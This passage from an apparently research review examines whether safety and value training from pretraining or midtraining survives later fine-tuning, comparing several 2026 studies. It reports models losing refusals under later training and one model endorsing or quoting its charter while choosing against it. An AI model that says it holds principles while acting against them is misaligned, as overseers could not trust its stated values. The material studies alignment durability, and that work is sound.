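The argument may not fully apply to real networks, where weights are seldom exactly zero and later training seldom leaves a feature completely untouched. It also isn't obvious that refusing a harmful request depends on features that ordinary requests never use. Feng and colleagues measured loss instead of judgments, and the last stage in their experiments was always SFT, so their results may not carry over to DPO or RL.

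Two changes to post-training also made its effects last longer. *Replay* mixed 1 percent of general web text into post-training, and *dropout* randomly switched off parts of the network during training. Both reduced later forgetting in the small models, even when pretraining had already included some of the target data. Replay helped less in the larger models.

### Teaching the reason before the behavior

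Training examples can show a model what to do without showing why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the reason first by training on documents about the intended behavior before alignment fine-tuning. The "model spec" in the title is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that Li and colleagues found such documents can shape how a model generalizes from examples that fit more than one explanation.

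Baines and colleagues reproduced this effect and then tried to make it fail. In their fictional world, a model decides which of five trading ships to send on a route. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained version chose profit 92 percent of the time.

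The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with choices that contradicted the midtraining. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, a drop of about 4.1 nats in log-odds. The profit-trained model chose profit 46 percent of the time, also a drop. The 164 examples were few compared with the charter model's 190 million tokens of midtraining text, but they were the only fine-tuning examples that favored either motive, since the other 8,028 fit both equally well.

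Midtraining only partly carried over to rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining on the full charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described these two rules without showing models applying them.

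The training method mattered too. In a Gemma 4 model, charter midtraining raised charter-following choices by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without written reasoning. Picking the cheapest ship may have earned reward more reliably because it is easier to get right than applying seven rules. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the more profitable ship.

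These results help explain why midtraining looks durable in some studies and fragile in others. Earlier text protected judgments in two cases where later training did not directly reward different behavior. The DPO data in Lu and colleagues' experiment rewarded general helpfulness, and the lost refusals were a side effect. Tice and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning contained nothing in favor of misaligned choices. Earlier text helped little or not at all against the bad advice and the 164 contrary examples, which did reward different behavior directly.

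### Early or late?

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, while Feng and colleagues found that early exposure was protective. Of three other results, some seem to support the first finding and some the second, but the studies compared different things.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing while holding the amount of training constant. They added short first-person moral reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10 percent of their pretraining documents. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining, but both trained on the same tokens overall. After identical SFT, the model with early exposure followed the constitution better and chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in unfamiliar dilemmas. In smaller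 models trained on less data, the gap in risky choices was only about 4 points.

The result was the opposite for resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals: the model that read the reflections only in midtraining did better than the one that read them throughout. The effect of timing may therefore differ between refusals and broader values. A third version, which read the reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining, did well on both.

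In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when in pretraining they began adding refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models further on grade-school math. Their account of the best starting point is inconsistent. In the abstract, they favor starting after 20 to 60 percent of pretraining, but in describing the results after math training, they favor starting at 0 or 20 percent. Starting earlier also meant adding more safety text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and amount.

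| Study | Timing compared | Training afterwards | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text before or after 500 million tokens of web text | SFT, then DPO | Safety text last |
| Feng and colleagues | Target data partly in pretraining, or only in post-training | SFT on another subject | Some early exposure |
| Minder and colleagues | Reflections throughout, or only in midtraining | SFT | Throughout for values, midtraining for jailbreaks |
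| Tice and colleagues | Documents throughout, or only near the end | SFT, then DPO | Similar results for throughout and the very end |
| Sam and colleagues | Safety text from 0, 20 or 60 percent onwards | SFT, then math | An early or intermediate start |

In most of these studies, models continued to see the "early" text, or text on the same subject, later in training. Minder and colleagues' reflections continued to the end of pretraining, as did Sam and colleagues' safety text and the documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training. Feng and colleagues usually returned to the same subject in post-training. Only Lu and colleagues tested safety text that stopped before the end, and the text they placed "first" came shortly before the last 500 million tokens. Their result suggests that protection fades if a model is trained on enough other text afterwards. It doesn't contradict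 the finding that starting earlier can help when the exposure continues.

Another disagreement may come from differences in what was tested. Tice and colleagues got good results from documents added near the end of pretraining, but Minder and colleagues found that midtraining alone did not improve judgments on unfamiliar dilemmas. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the kinds of choice they tested, whereas Minder and colleagues did not write theirs with the test dilemmas in mind. Late text might be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, while applying a value to new ones might take longer exposure. To test this directly, researchers could add the same documents at different points in training, then measure the models' judgments on familiar and unfamiliar cases before and after further fine-tuning.

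### Testing after more training

The two copies in Lu and colleagues' study had nearly the same refusal rate after SFT, and the models in Feng and colleagues' study had nearly the same loss after post-training. In both studies, the differences appeared only with further training. A developer choosing between two checkpoints could therefore give copies of both a short round of the training they are likely to receive later, then repeat the original tests.

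The trial should resemble that later training, because the size of the difference depends on the training used. Safety text preserved 8.2 points of refusal under DPO on Lu and colleagues' main preference data, but only 2.3 points under DPO on a smaller set of votes from human users. The test should also include harmless requests, and comparing the models' log-odds before the trial would show whether one was already closer to changing its answers.

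The tests should also include decisions, not just questions about principles. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the charter-trained model mostly stopped following the charter after the 164 contrary examples, but it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as it did without them.
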